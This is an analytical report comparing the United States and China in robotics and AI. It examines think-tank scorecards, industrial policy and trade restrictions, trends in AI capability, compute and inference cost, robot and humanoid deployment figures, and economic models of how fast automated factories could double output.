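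His reply is a stronger argument against enthusiasm about chatbot downloads than against the possibility of AI that can do most cognitive work. Unlike electric motors, capable AI systems might be able to redesign factories, train staff and write the software that connects them to other machines. If so, the country with the best models could also adopt them fastest. Three industrial revolutions are too few cases to rule this out. AI would still have trouble speeding up the physical part of adoption, such as replacing machinery that has years of use left.

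Ding's theory is also less favourable to China than it first appears. A country that makes the world's robots but uses them mainly in a few kinds of factory resembles Germany with its lead in chemicals. A country that imports robots and uses them well in warehouses, hospitals and building sites would better fit his pattern of success. Under his theory, using robots widely matters far more than making them.

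### How SCSP scores the two countries

*The Robot Deficit*, a 2026 assessment by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, compares the United States and China in robotics for advanced manufacturing. SCSP's analysts choose several measures in each of five categories, rate both countries from 1 to 5 on every measure, and give more weight to the measures they consider most informative. The weighted averages determine which country leads each category.

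| Category | What it covers | Leader | SCSP's main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation leadership | Inventing and refining the technology | United States, narrowly | Strong in simulation and in models that turn images and instructions into robot movements |
| Industrial capacity | Producing at scale | China, by a wide margin | Factories, parts suppliers and raw materials |
| Market ecosystem | Customers and investment | China | Huge domestic demand; American investors prefer software |
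| Talent pipeline | Training and attracting workers | China | About 100 new robotics degree courses; the United States still attracts the very best researchers |
| National leverage | Government strategy and support | China | Coordinated state backing; the United States has no comprehensive strategy |

SCSP judges that China has a decisive lead, which will probably grow unless the United States makes a concerted effort. SCSP's finding on talent fits Ding's theory especially well. Ding thinks a broad supply of competent engineers matters more than a small elite, and SCSP finds that China is building that broad supply while the United States attracts the elite.

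The method has limits, some of which SCSP acknowledges. Expert judgement fills gaps in the data, and Chinese figures may be missing or wrong. SCSP doesn't calculate an overall score because that would require assumptions about how much each category matters. But it bases its overall verdict on how many categories each country leads and by how much, which also requires such assumptions. People who put models first would say that a lead in innovation could eventually produce leads in the other four categories. The scorecard can't settle that disagreement because it compares the countries within robotics and doesn't assess the value of robotics relative to general AI.

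Countries also score higher in the last category for having a national strategy, whether or not it works, and SCSP has campaigned for such a strategy. The framework does not automatically favour China, though. In SCSP's *State of Competition* (2026), the United States leads slightly in quantum technology and is ahead in biotechnology innovation, commercialisation and talent. The results for small nuclear reactors are more like those for robots, with the United States ahead in innovation and China in the capacity to build.

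### China's programme

China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) puts robots at the centre of industrial policy. The International Federation of Robotics says the plan shifts the emphasis from traditional automation to robots that use AI, and that thousands of regional and industry plans must follow it. In January 2026, eight government departments added an "AI Plus Manufacturing" plan, which calls for training grounds, pilot production facilities and early use in factories.

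A further drive began in June. According to Cheung, the government wants to identify more than 100 valuable uses for humanoids and related robots by the end of 2026, and to be able to deploy tens of thousands of humanoids by then. Provinces and state-owned companies have to provide real workplaces and check whether the robots improve productivity, safety and reliability. If a use succeeds in one place, similar facilities are supposed to copy it. The drive is an attempt to start the data loop by supplying the customers that a young industry lacks.

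Cheung cites a Reuters review that found Chinese authorities had directed more than $20 billion towards humanoids and related technologies. Government purchases of humanoids and associated systems rose 45-fold, from about 4.7 million yuan in 2023 to 214 million yuan in 2024, but the later figure is only about $30 million. On these numbers, the state had spent far more on developing robots than on buying them, which helps to explain the June drive.

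Official enthusiasm has also attracted too many companies. In November 2025 China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned that the country had more than 150 companies making humanoid robots, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. It said near-identical products could crowd out research. Cheung and Cheng report that some local governments refund part of the price of robots or tie discounts on electricity and land to automation targets. Such incentives can lead companies to install robots they have no use for.

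Many humanoid robots work as performers or data collectors. They have danced on television at Lunar New Year and run a half-marathon in Beijing, but the International Federation of Robotics says their use in production has not gone beyond demonstrations and pilot projects. It doesn't expect mass adoption in factories or homes in the near or medium term. Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) warns that demonstrations are a poor guide to progress, because a robot that performs a task well on stage may fail when conditions change.

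Waste doesn't prove that the policy will fail. Casado and Neuberger say fierce competition in Chinese robotics quickly eliminates weak firms and leaves strong ones like Unitree. They see a precedent in solar panels, where Chinese companies drove most foreign rivals out of the market. But solar panels already worked when Chinese factories made them cheap. Humanoids can't yet do most factory jobs reliably, and building 50,000 of them won't necessarily make them reliable. The precedent is more convincing for motors, reducers and ordinary factory arms, which already have paying customers.

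### American policy

The United States has so far done more to restrict foreign robots than to help its own factories build or use them. In December 2025 the administration was considering an executive order to promote the robotics industry, according to OODA Loop's *After AI push, Trump administration is now looking to robots*. In mid-2026 Cheung was still asking the White House for a national strategy. Four senators from both parties introduced a bill in June to create a commission to study American competitiveness and recommend policies, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Establish National Commission on Robotics* (2026).

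The restrictions have moved faster. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids and four-legged robots, to a list of equipment it considers a security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and new models on the list generally can't get it. National-security officials had warned that such robots could spy on Americans, that attackers could take control of them remotely, and that relying on foreign suppliers could disrupt the economy.

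The ban covers robots from allied countries as well as China, unless the Department of War approves them. But it leaves out models that the FCC has already authorised, and it doesn't affect purchases by the federal government. On 22 July, the House of Representatives passed a version of the annual defence bill that would partly close the second gap by stopping the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026).

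On 28 October Trump signed a proclamation declaring that imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts threaten national security. As Stan (2026) reports in *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*, the White House argues that the country needs these machines to build ships, aircraft and munitions, and that American companies don't make enough of them. The proclamation orders trade talks but imposes no tariffs yet. Officials have 180 days, until late April 2027, to update the president. If the talks fail, he may impose tariffs or quotas, or create a programme to encourage investment in American production.

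The arguments for robots support different policies on imported robots. Someone worried about war might accept expensive imports for a few years if they lead to more domestic production. Someone persuaded by Ding would want American factories to buy the best robots at the lowest price, wherever they are made, and would see a tariff as a tax on adoption. Protection could also give American robot makers more customers to learn from, but only if factories buy American robots instead of going without.

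Government purchasing would avoid much of this conflict. Cheung's model is a 2025 agreement in which the Department of War invested in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years, and made a long-term commitment to buy magnets. A similar deal for robots or reducers could give manufacturers a reason to expand without making imported machines more expensive for everyone else, although taxpayers would bear the cost if the products were poor.

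## How fast do AI models scale, and what physical inputs do they need?

AI models have improved much faster than any factory has grown, which is a large part of the case for prioritizing them over physical automation. Some of the usual statistics track how capable the best model is, while others track how much a customer pays for a fixed job. Capability and price both depend partly on better software and partly on companies buying far more chips and buildings, so it helps to know how much of the improvement comes from software and how much from spending.

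### Capability

Any single AI benchmark soon stops being useful, because models go from failing most of it to passing most of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

Epoch AI measures the trend by fitting a straight line through the scores of models that set a record when they came out. The line has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. For non-reasoning models, the rate was 6 points a year.

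The steeper line is based on 13 models, the last of them from June 2026. If it continued to mid-November, it would reach about 168, with a 90% range for the next record of roughly 164 to 174. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly matched it. Both are about six points above the trend, or five months ahead of it. That is at the edge of the expected range, so progress may have sped up again, but two models are weak evidence. Some of the six points could also come from a change in how the index is calculated. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, dates that change to 4 November, after the line was fitted.

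A point on the index has no fixed practical value, and even if an index like this ranks models reliably, the gaps between their scores can be inaccurate. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a similar scale from 4,605 scores and found signs that answers to six of the ten benchmarks linking older and newer models had leaked into training data. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but under two of the paper's three statistical methods it roughly halved the effect of rising capability on a price index based on the scale.

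In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Kelly Hong reports that Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, and that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. When people graded the work against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

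These results come from one organisation, and a single round of tests can't give a growth rate. They do suggest that benchmarks overstate how close models are to replacing a researcher, probably because benchmarks favour questions whose answers are easy to check. The gain of 14 points a year is real progress, but the amount of useful work an employer gets from the models may not rise at the same rate.

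### Compute

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The largest models now use about 10,000 times as much training compute as the largest in 2020. Developers achieved this by running more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year.

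The supply of chips has grown more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which draws on company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Chips sold in the past 12 months make up about 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold. A country that could buy no new chips for a year would end it with about 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had.

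Part of the increase comes from better chips. Epoch AI divides the combined performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Between 2023 and 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. It was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures use the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, which real workloads often don't reach.

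If computing power grows 2.5-fold each year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much of it, spending must grow about 1.7-fold. Epoch's spending figures total about $120 billion for 2024 and $196 billion for 2025, which is close to that rate. So more than half of the growth in computing power, in proportional terms, comes from buying more chips.

Training compute is growing twice as fast as the supply of chips, so its growth will eventually have to slow to match. At these rates, the share of the world's new computing power that goes into the largest training run doubles every year. If that share were 1% today, it would reach 100% in less than seven years. Developers still have some room to expand, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. They can also train for longer, but a run lasting several years would produce a model that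 was out of date on release.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

Companies that use AI care more about the cost of a particular job than about record performance. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch's measurements on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each benchmark, Epoch looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over three years. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, which makes the same performance about 13 times cheaper each year. Mathematics became 16 to 19 times cheaper each year, and games 7 to 10 times.

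In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. This 725-fold fall in price is far more than the roughly 40-fold fall that the average rate would have produced over the same period.

The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new. At first it falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge extra, until competitors and better technology bring the price down.

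Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT get a lower figure of 5 to 10 times a year in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They multiply the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token at the cheapest provider. They then compare models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover science, mathematics and software engineering, though the software sample has only 19 models.

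The choice of scores and dates could easily account for the gap between the two estimates, 10 and 13. In the MIT data, the cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. Epoch AI's earlier estimates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues think those were higher partly because they used the price per token, and newer models often need many more tokens to answer the same question.

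Zhu's result is harder to reconcile with the others. After adjusting for capability, Zhu finds that list prices per token fell by only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and did not fall in the last seven months. The main difference is that Zhu's index covers the whole market, including expensive models, whereas Epoch follows the cheapest model that can do the job. A customer who keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model may see prices fall at something like Epoch's rate, but one who stays with the same model saves very little, because the prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year.

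Zhu also finds no clear fall in the price per completed task. Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, so this doesn't refute Epoch's figure. But it is a good reason not to assume that a typical company's AI bill will shrink by a factor of 13 each year.

### Why the newest models cost more to run

Using the best model is getting more expensive, even as older capabilities get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running frontier models on the benchmarks they studied rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. This cost is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token, and reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer. If the price per token halves but a new model uses ten times as many tokens, the cost rises fivefold. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

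Some of the progress on benchmarks therefore comes from spending more money. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. Spending made much less difference on the mathematics and software tests, possibly because developers had trained models specifically for those kinds of problems.

The table shows how the cost of a task that costs $100 today would change over two years if each rate continued. For a newly reached score, the calculation also assumes that the decline in cost slows steadily from the faster rate to the slower one.

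| What the customer buys | Yearly change | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score, Epoch's average | 13 times cheaper | $7.70 | $0.59 |
| Same score, newly reached today | 75 times cheaper, slowing to 4.7 | $2.70 | $0.28 |
| Same score, first reached two years ago | 4.7 times cheaper | $21 | $4.50 |
| Same score, MIT's high estimate | 10 times cheaper | $10 | $1 |
| Same score, MIT's low estimate | 5 times cheaper | $20 | $4 |
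| Same capability and number of tokens, Zhu | 40% cheaper | $60 | $36 |
| Same computation on better chips | 49% more per dollar | $67 | $45 |
| Newest model each year, low estimate | 3 times dearer | $300 | $900 |
| Newest model each year, high estimate | 18 times dearer | $1,800 | $32,400 |

Few customers would pay $32,400 for a task that cost $100 two years earlier, so the highest rate probably can't last long outside benchmarks. The cheapest results also save less than they seem to if someone has to check the work. If checking takes $20 of a person's time, the total can't fall below $20 even if the model is free.

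Better chips alone would bring the task down only to $45, so most of the fall in the Epoch and MIT estimates must come from something else. Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, because competition keeps their prices close to the cost of running them. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that prices still fell threefold each year. They attribute this to better algorithms, defined broadly to include better training data and distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one.

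### Data centres

Companies can build a gigawatt data centre, which uses about as much power as a million American homes, in roughly 2.1 years, according to Epoch AI. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed for a fixed task by two-thirds each year, the same chips will do about ten times as much of today's work by the time such a data centre opens. A company or country that begins building in December 2026 will have no capacity from that site until about the start of 2029, and until then it will have to use or rent existing capacity.

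The largest known AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch. China can put up buildings and power stations quickly, so the difference probably has more to do with chips than construction.

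These projects are now large enough to show up in national statistics. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking made up 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Memory and the number of agents

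AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data quickly. The memory holds the model's weights and a working record of each session. An AI agent on a long task builds up a long record, so a chip can run out of memory before processing power. Production of this memory also limits how many AI chips the industry can make.

Epoch's estimate that 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents could run at once starts from this limit. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) converts projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 into the number of Nvidia GB300 chips they could supply, then multiplies that number by how many agents each chip can run at once. For example, if there were enough memory for ten million chips and each ran ten agents, the total would be 100 million.

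An agent here means one continuously running session of a model. It can work all 168 hours of the week, as many as 4.2 people working 40 hours each. In hours worked, the range is therefore equivalent to about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

The headline figure assumes that every chip runs agents, but developers also need chips for training and experiments. Li and Bye use 20% as a conservative share for work that earns revenue. On that assumption, about 7 million to 34 million agents would be working for customers, for as many total hours as roughly 28 million to 144 million employees. Slow construction could delay even those agents, because chips can't run them until they are installed. Agents and employees also differ in how much they produce per hour. Agents can work much faster, but Epoch's test on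 real work suggests that someone would have to redo or correct a good deal of their output.

The choice of model matters even more than these adjustments. If the same hardware ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model, it could support about 1.9 billion agents, at least 11 times as many as with frontier models. A country that wants the best models for everything faces a tight memory limit, but it could loosen that limit considerably by using efficient models where they may be good enough, such as for checking invoices or scheduling deliveries.

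Memory prices suggest that the shortage is real. TrendForce, a market research firm, expects revenue from DRAM, the type of memory that includes high-bandwidth memory, to rise by 303% in 2026 to $618.7 billion. Manufacturers can't quadruple their output in a year, so most of that increase must come from higher prices, which TrendForce expects to keep rising through 2027. But new hardware is making better use of the supply. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines chip sales with an index that counts memory, the links between chips, and processing speed. By that measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

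### How much of the growth is hardware

The MIT and Epoch figures allow a rough split between growth from algorithms and growth from hardware. If algorithms triple the amount of work of a fixed quality that a chip can do each year, and the supply of computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the total amount of AI work grows 7.5-fold a year. Hardware accounts for about 45% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Using Li's figure of 4.6-fold growth in computing power instead, the total grows nearly 14-fold and hardware's share is about 58%. Hardware therefore accounts for roughly half of what looks like software growth.

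Even that may overstate software's contribution. Distillation counts as an algorithmic gain in the MIT estimate, but it requires first training the large model that the small one imitates. Researchers also need chips to test new algorithms. There is no comparable split for the most capable models, because points on the index don't convert into amounts of work. However, Epoch AI describes progress as dominated by scale.

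Suppose a country could get no new chips for two years while its rival's supply kept growing 2.5-fold a year. If both had the same algorithms, improvements in those algorithms would still let the first country's AI work grow ninefold, but its rival's would grow 56-fold. The first country could match its rival's model quality for a while and still fall far behind in how much work its models do.

Being good at ordinary manufacturing helps a country build data centres, transformers and cooling equipment, but it can't convert a car plant to make high-bandwidth memory. Both the United States and China rely heavily on foreign plants for their most advanced chips or memory.

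## How fast could robots and factories multiply?

Factory robots multiply much more slowly than AI compute. About 5 million industrial robots were at work in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' latest count, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate, the number doubles in about eight years. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months.

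Some forecasters expect the number of robots and factories to double every year or so once AI can run them. Their forecasts depend on a few figures, such as the price of a robot and the time it takes to build a factory, so it is fairly easy to recalculate the estimates and see which assumptions matter.

### Factory robots

Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025. The total in operation grew by only about 410,000, so almost a third of the new robots replaced old ones. The IFR expects installations to rise to 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If factories keep retiring about 4% of their robots each year, the total would reach roughly 7 million by the end of 2029. The industry expects gradual growth, though forecasts of this kind tend to extend past trends and would probably miss a sudden change.

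China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59%, and the United States installed almost 38,500. China installed almost 60,000 more than in the previous year, an increase larger than the American total. Chinese manufacturers sold 15% more robots at home than in 2024, but the market grew by 20%, so their share fell from 57% to 55%.

### Robot density

Robot density is the number of industrial robots in operation per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The United States had a density of 307 in 2024, compared with 166 in China. South Korea has 1,220. The International Federation of Robotics used to rank China well above the United States, with 470 against 295 in 2023, and many reports on competition in robotics repeated those figures.

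IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* (April 2026) attributes China's new figure to updated data on its workforce. In *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, the blogger ameliakmichael had already identified the probable error, an undercount of manufacturing workers. China had about 1.76 million robots in 2023, so a density of 470 implies about 37 million manufacturing workers. That is close to a figure in China's statistical yearbook that leaves out private companies and rural employers. A national census counted 105 million manufacturing employees and another 18 million people who were self-employed. The employees alone give a density of 167. The IFR's new figure implies a workforce of about 120 million, so it probably includes the self-employed too.

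Density measures how automated a country's manufacturing is on average, and it is a poor guide to how much the country can make. China can have the most robots in the world and only a modest density because it has so many factory workers. For a long war, the total number of robots is the main figure to consider. Density is closer to what Ding cares about, how widely a country uses a technology, but it also depends on what the country makes. Carmakers bought 13,500 of the roughly 38,000 robots that American companies installed in 2025, according to The Robot Report's *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (2026). A country with a big car industry can therefore have a high density even if its other factories have few robots.

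The American lead in density may not last. China's density rose by 17% in 2024, while the American figure rose by 4%. At those rates, China would catch up in about five years. Jeff Burnstein, president of the American trade group A3, told The Robot Report that China was likely to advance quickly.

### Humanoid robots

Sales of humanoids are growing much faster, from a tiny base. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments at more than 22,000 in the first half of the year. The nine-month total was over 38,000, according to ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026), a Russian news report on Counterpoint's figures. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for the whole year, about three times the total in its *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*.

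Shipments that triple every year double in a little over seven months. If humanoid shipments kept growing at this year's expected rate, they would reach about 4.6 million in 2030. The market research firm IDC (2026) expects only about 510,000. IDC's forecast still implies growth of almost 80% a year from Counterpoint's figure for 2026, but it is lower than the number of ordinary factory robots installed in 2025.

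All of these counts are rough. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports estimates of 22,000 robots from Counterpoint and 19,100 from another firm, along with a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. The firms agree that Chinese companies lead. AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 robots in 2025, while American rivals such as Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred at most, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Fortune (2026).

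Few of these robots do factory work. Entertainment, research and data collection accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and logistics for 5%, or about 4,000 robots in total. This may be changing. UBTECH, which sells mainly to makers of cars and electronics, shipped about 1,000 humanoids in the first half of the year and about 3,200 in the third quarter, judging by its market share.

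Humanoid robot prices have fallen enough to affect the forecasts. Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly wants to cut the price of its full-size Optimus to $20,000. AgiBot had revenue of almost $300 million in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is about $31,000 for each of the 9,700 humanoids it shipped, though the average price was probably lower because some revenue must have come from other products and services. But the cheapest robots are small and often work as performers, so their prices may be a poor guide to the price of a capable factory robot.

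### How long a robot takes to pay for another one

Davidson and Hadshar's note for Forethought gives two estimates of how quickly robots could double in number, both about a year. Both assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their own bodies, but that the robots and factories are no better than today's. No such AI exists yet. Humanoids in Chinese factories are still "only half as efficient as humans", according to an assessment that MERICS, a German research institute on China, quotes. Because the estimates describe what might happen after a breakthrough, today's slow growth in factory robots is little evidence against them.

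The first estimate is of how long factories take to produce their own value in new equipment. American manufacturing had $5.4 trillion of buildings and machinery in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value, meaning its sales minus the cost of the materials and services it bought. (The note gives both figures in billions, which must be a slip, since American private industry has about $27 trillion of such capital. Its summary table also inverts both formulas, although the examples in the text are right.) Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives about 2.1 years. If each new machine immediately began helping to make more machines, growth would compound, and the doubling time would be about 1.4 years.

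Davidson and Hadshar get from two years to one or less by assuming that AI management would make factories two to four times as productive. That is generous, since some of the best factories are more productive because they have better machines. They also leave out the cost of labour, which they put at very roughly half of the total, because they expect robots to be cheaper than people and to work day and night. If robots cost as much as the workers they replaced and the factories ran no more hours than before, only half of the value would be left to reinvest, and two years would become four. Depending on these assumptions, the same two official figures can give anything from six months to four years.

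Manufacturers also depend on other industries for ore, electricity and transport, so the new factories can't run unless those industries grow too. Power stations need much more capital per dollar of output than factories do.

The second estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar multiply this by three because a robot could work day and night, and by two because AI would direct it as well as the most productive workers. The robot would therefore do $240,000 worth of work a year, and at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

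| Price of the robot | How it works | Value per year | Time to earn its price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Day and night, twice as productive as a person | $240,000 | 5 months |
| $100,000 | Day and night, as productive as a person | $120,000 | 10 months |
| $100,000 | Day and night, half as productive | $60,000 | 20 months |
| $30,000 | Day and night, half as productive | $60,000 | 6 months |
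| $30,000 | Day and night, replacing work paid at $30 an hour | $263,000 | 6 weeks |

The last row is Binder's version. At $30,000, even a robot only as efficient as today's factory humanoids would be an excellent investment if it could work around the clock at any job. The table also shows that a lower price can make up for much of a robot's inefficiency.

However, a robot that has earned the price of another robot has not yet covered the full cost of doubling. The price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, because the manufacturer spreads that cost over about ten years of production. If the number of robots doubles in one year, the robots' earnings have to cover the new factories within that year, so the factory cost per robot is ten times as high. Suppose that $20,000 of the $100,000 price goes towards the factory. The robots' earnings would then cover the full cost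 of doubling in about 13 months. If the factory's share is $50,000, this would take about 19 months.

Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar range of one to two years at this stage. They then halve it, assuming that half the cost of building robots pays for human thinking, which AI would do almost for free. They rightly put less weight on this estimate than on the first, because it values every hour of work at today's wage. Wages for manual work would fall if tens of millions of robots were available to do it, and each robot would then take longer to pay for itself.

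Investors could push growth above the rate at which robots pay for themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a similar payback time in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and point out that anything with a 200% annual return would attract a lot of outside money. The limit would then be how fast companies can build robots. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in number about every two years when demand was strong. Davidson and Hadshar's overall conclusion is more cautious than their headline estimates, as they expect early doublings to take a few years rather than months or decades.

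### Binder's model of the whole economy

Binder avoids the problem of missing suppliers by using input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, lists how much electricity, ore and machining smelters bought in a year. Other official tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. The latest detailed tables cover 402 industries in 2017.

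Binder uses these tables to calculate how fast the economy could grow if it put everything it made into making more. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the method. As a simple example, suppose an economy has only two industries, one making steel and the other making machines, and they use up the following inputs over a year.

| Output | Steel used | Machines used |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tonnes of steel | 20 tonnes | 20 |
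| 100 machines | 80 tonnes | 30 |
| Total | 100 tonnes | 50 |

This economy can start the year with 100 tonnes of steel and 50 machines and end it with 200 tonnes and 100 machines. The ratio of steel to machines is unchanged, so the economy can double again next year. No other mix allows faster growth for long. If the economy made more steel and fewer machines, it would soon have too few machines to use all its steel. Von Neumann's maximum growth rate is the highest rate at which the output of every good keeps up with the need for it as an input. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* sets this out more formally.

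Binder's actual calculation, in the technical post *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, has the same form but uses 398 industries. It also allows for machines that last for years and wear out gradually, and it adds the cost of the robots and computers that would replace the workers. The table converts the post's growth rates into doubling times.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
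|---|---|
| Free labour, with equipment in use as much as today | 1.1 years |
| Robots and computers at their expected cost | 1.2 years |
| Robots and computers at ten times that cost | Just over 2 years |
| Expected cost, with equipment running at emergency levels | 11 months |
| The same, with construction delays and costlier mining | 1.2 years |
| The same, with part of the output going to consumption | 2.2 years |

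An automated economy could grow much faster than today's because it could reinvest far more of its output. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories today would be pointless because nobody would be available to work in them. If robots did the work, each new factory could help make the robots it needed.

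Binder says that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect the growth rate, but in his own technical post it lengthens the doubling time from about 15 months to more than two years. That is a large difference between rivals, even if it leaves the overall conclusion intact. The cost of computing is also very uncertain. Binder assumes that one server with eight AI chips can replace more than a hundred workers. He bases this on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, for which plausible values span four orders of magnitude. He accepts that growth would be much slower if AI needed a thousand times as much computing, though he doesn't expect that to last long.

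Construction delays matter more in a fast-growing economy. If output doubles every ten months, a machine that sits idle in an unfinished factory for ten months uses resources that could have grown into two machines by then. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Building materials wait about half the construction time on average, because builders add much of the material towards the end. Binder therefore assumes a six-month wait for buildings and one month for equipment, which is reasonable for factories that take a year to build. If output doubles every ten months, a six-month wait makes buildings effectively about 50% more expensive.

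The results look similar for other rich countries, although Binder uses a simpler version of the model for them. He couldn't find reliable data for China, but he expects it could grow somewhat faster because its economy relies more on labour that robots could replace.

Input-output tables have a good record over short periods. In 1945 their inventor, Wassily Leontief, used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. But that economy still mostly served consumers, while Binder applies the same kind of fixed input requirements to one that would mainly make machinery, metals and buildings, and would grow many times larger. He thinks this makes his estimate conservative, since engineers would find better methods once factories no longer had to suit people. He is probably right about layouts and working hours. The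 claim is less obviously true of specialised equipment that only a few companies know how to make, because the tables record what such equipment costs, not how hard it would be to make ten times as much.

### The slow start

Each doubling would take one year once the economy had reorganised itself for growth. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. Suppose the economy in the two-industry example started with 100 tonnes of steel but only 20 machines. In the first year it could make 50 tonnes of steel and 50 machines, which would leave it with 50 machines and, counting unused steel, 105 tonnes. Its steel would have barely increased, but from then on both could double every year.

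*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* applies this reasoning to the American economy, divided into 71 sectors. Binder treats the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as the best single measure of the economy's size, because every other sector needs energy. Machinery and metals double within months, but utilities take years because they are already large and expensive to expand.

| Output of utilities | Equipment in use as much as today | Emergency levels | Emergency levels, with half-year delays and half of output saved |
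|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years | 4.3 years |
| Four times today's | 6.2 years | 3.8 years | 6.6 years |

The last column is the most believable of the three, but its figures still depend on AI being able to do all the work from the first day and investors starting to shift their money at once. A lead in AI would therefore take at least several years to become a lead in physical output by this route. If software improved at the rate in the MIT estimates, AI models could do about a hundred times as much work per chip by the time electricity output had doubled.

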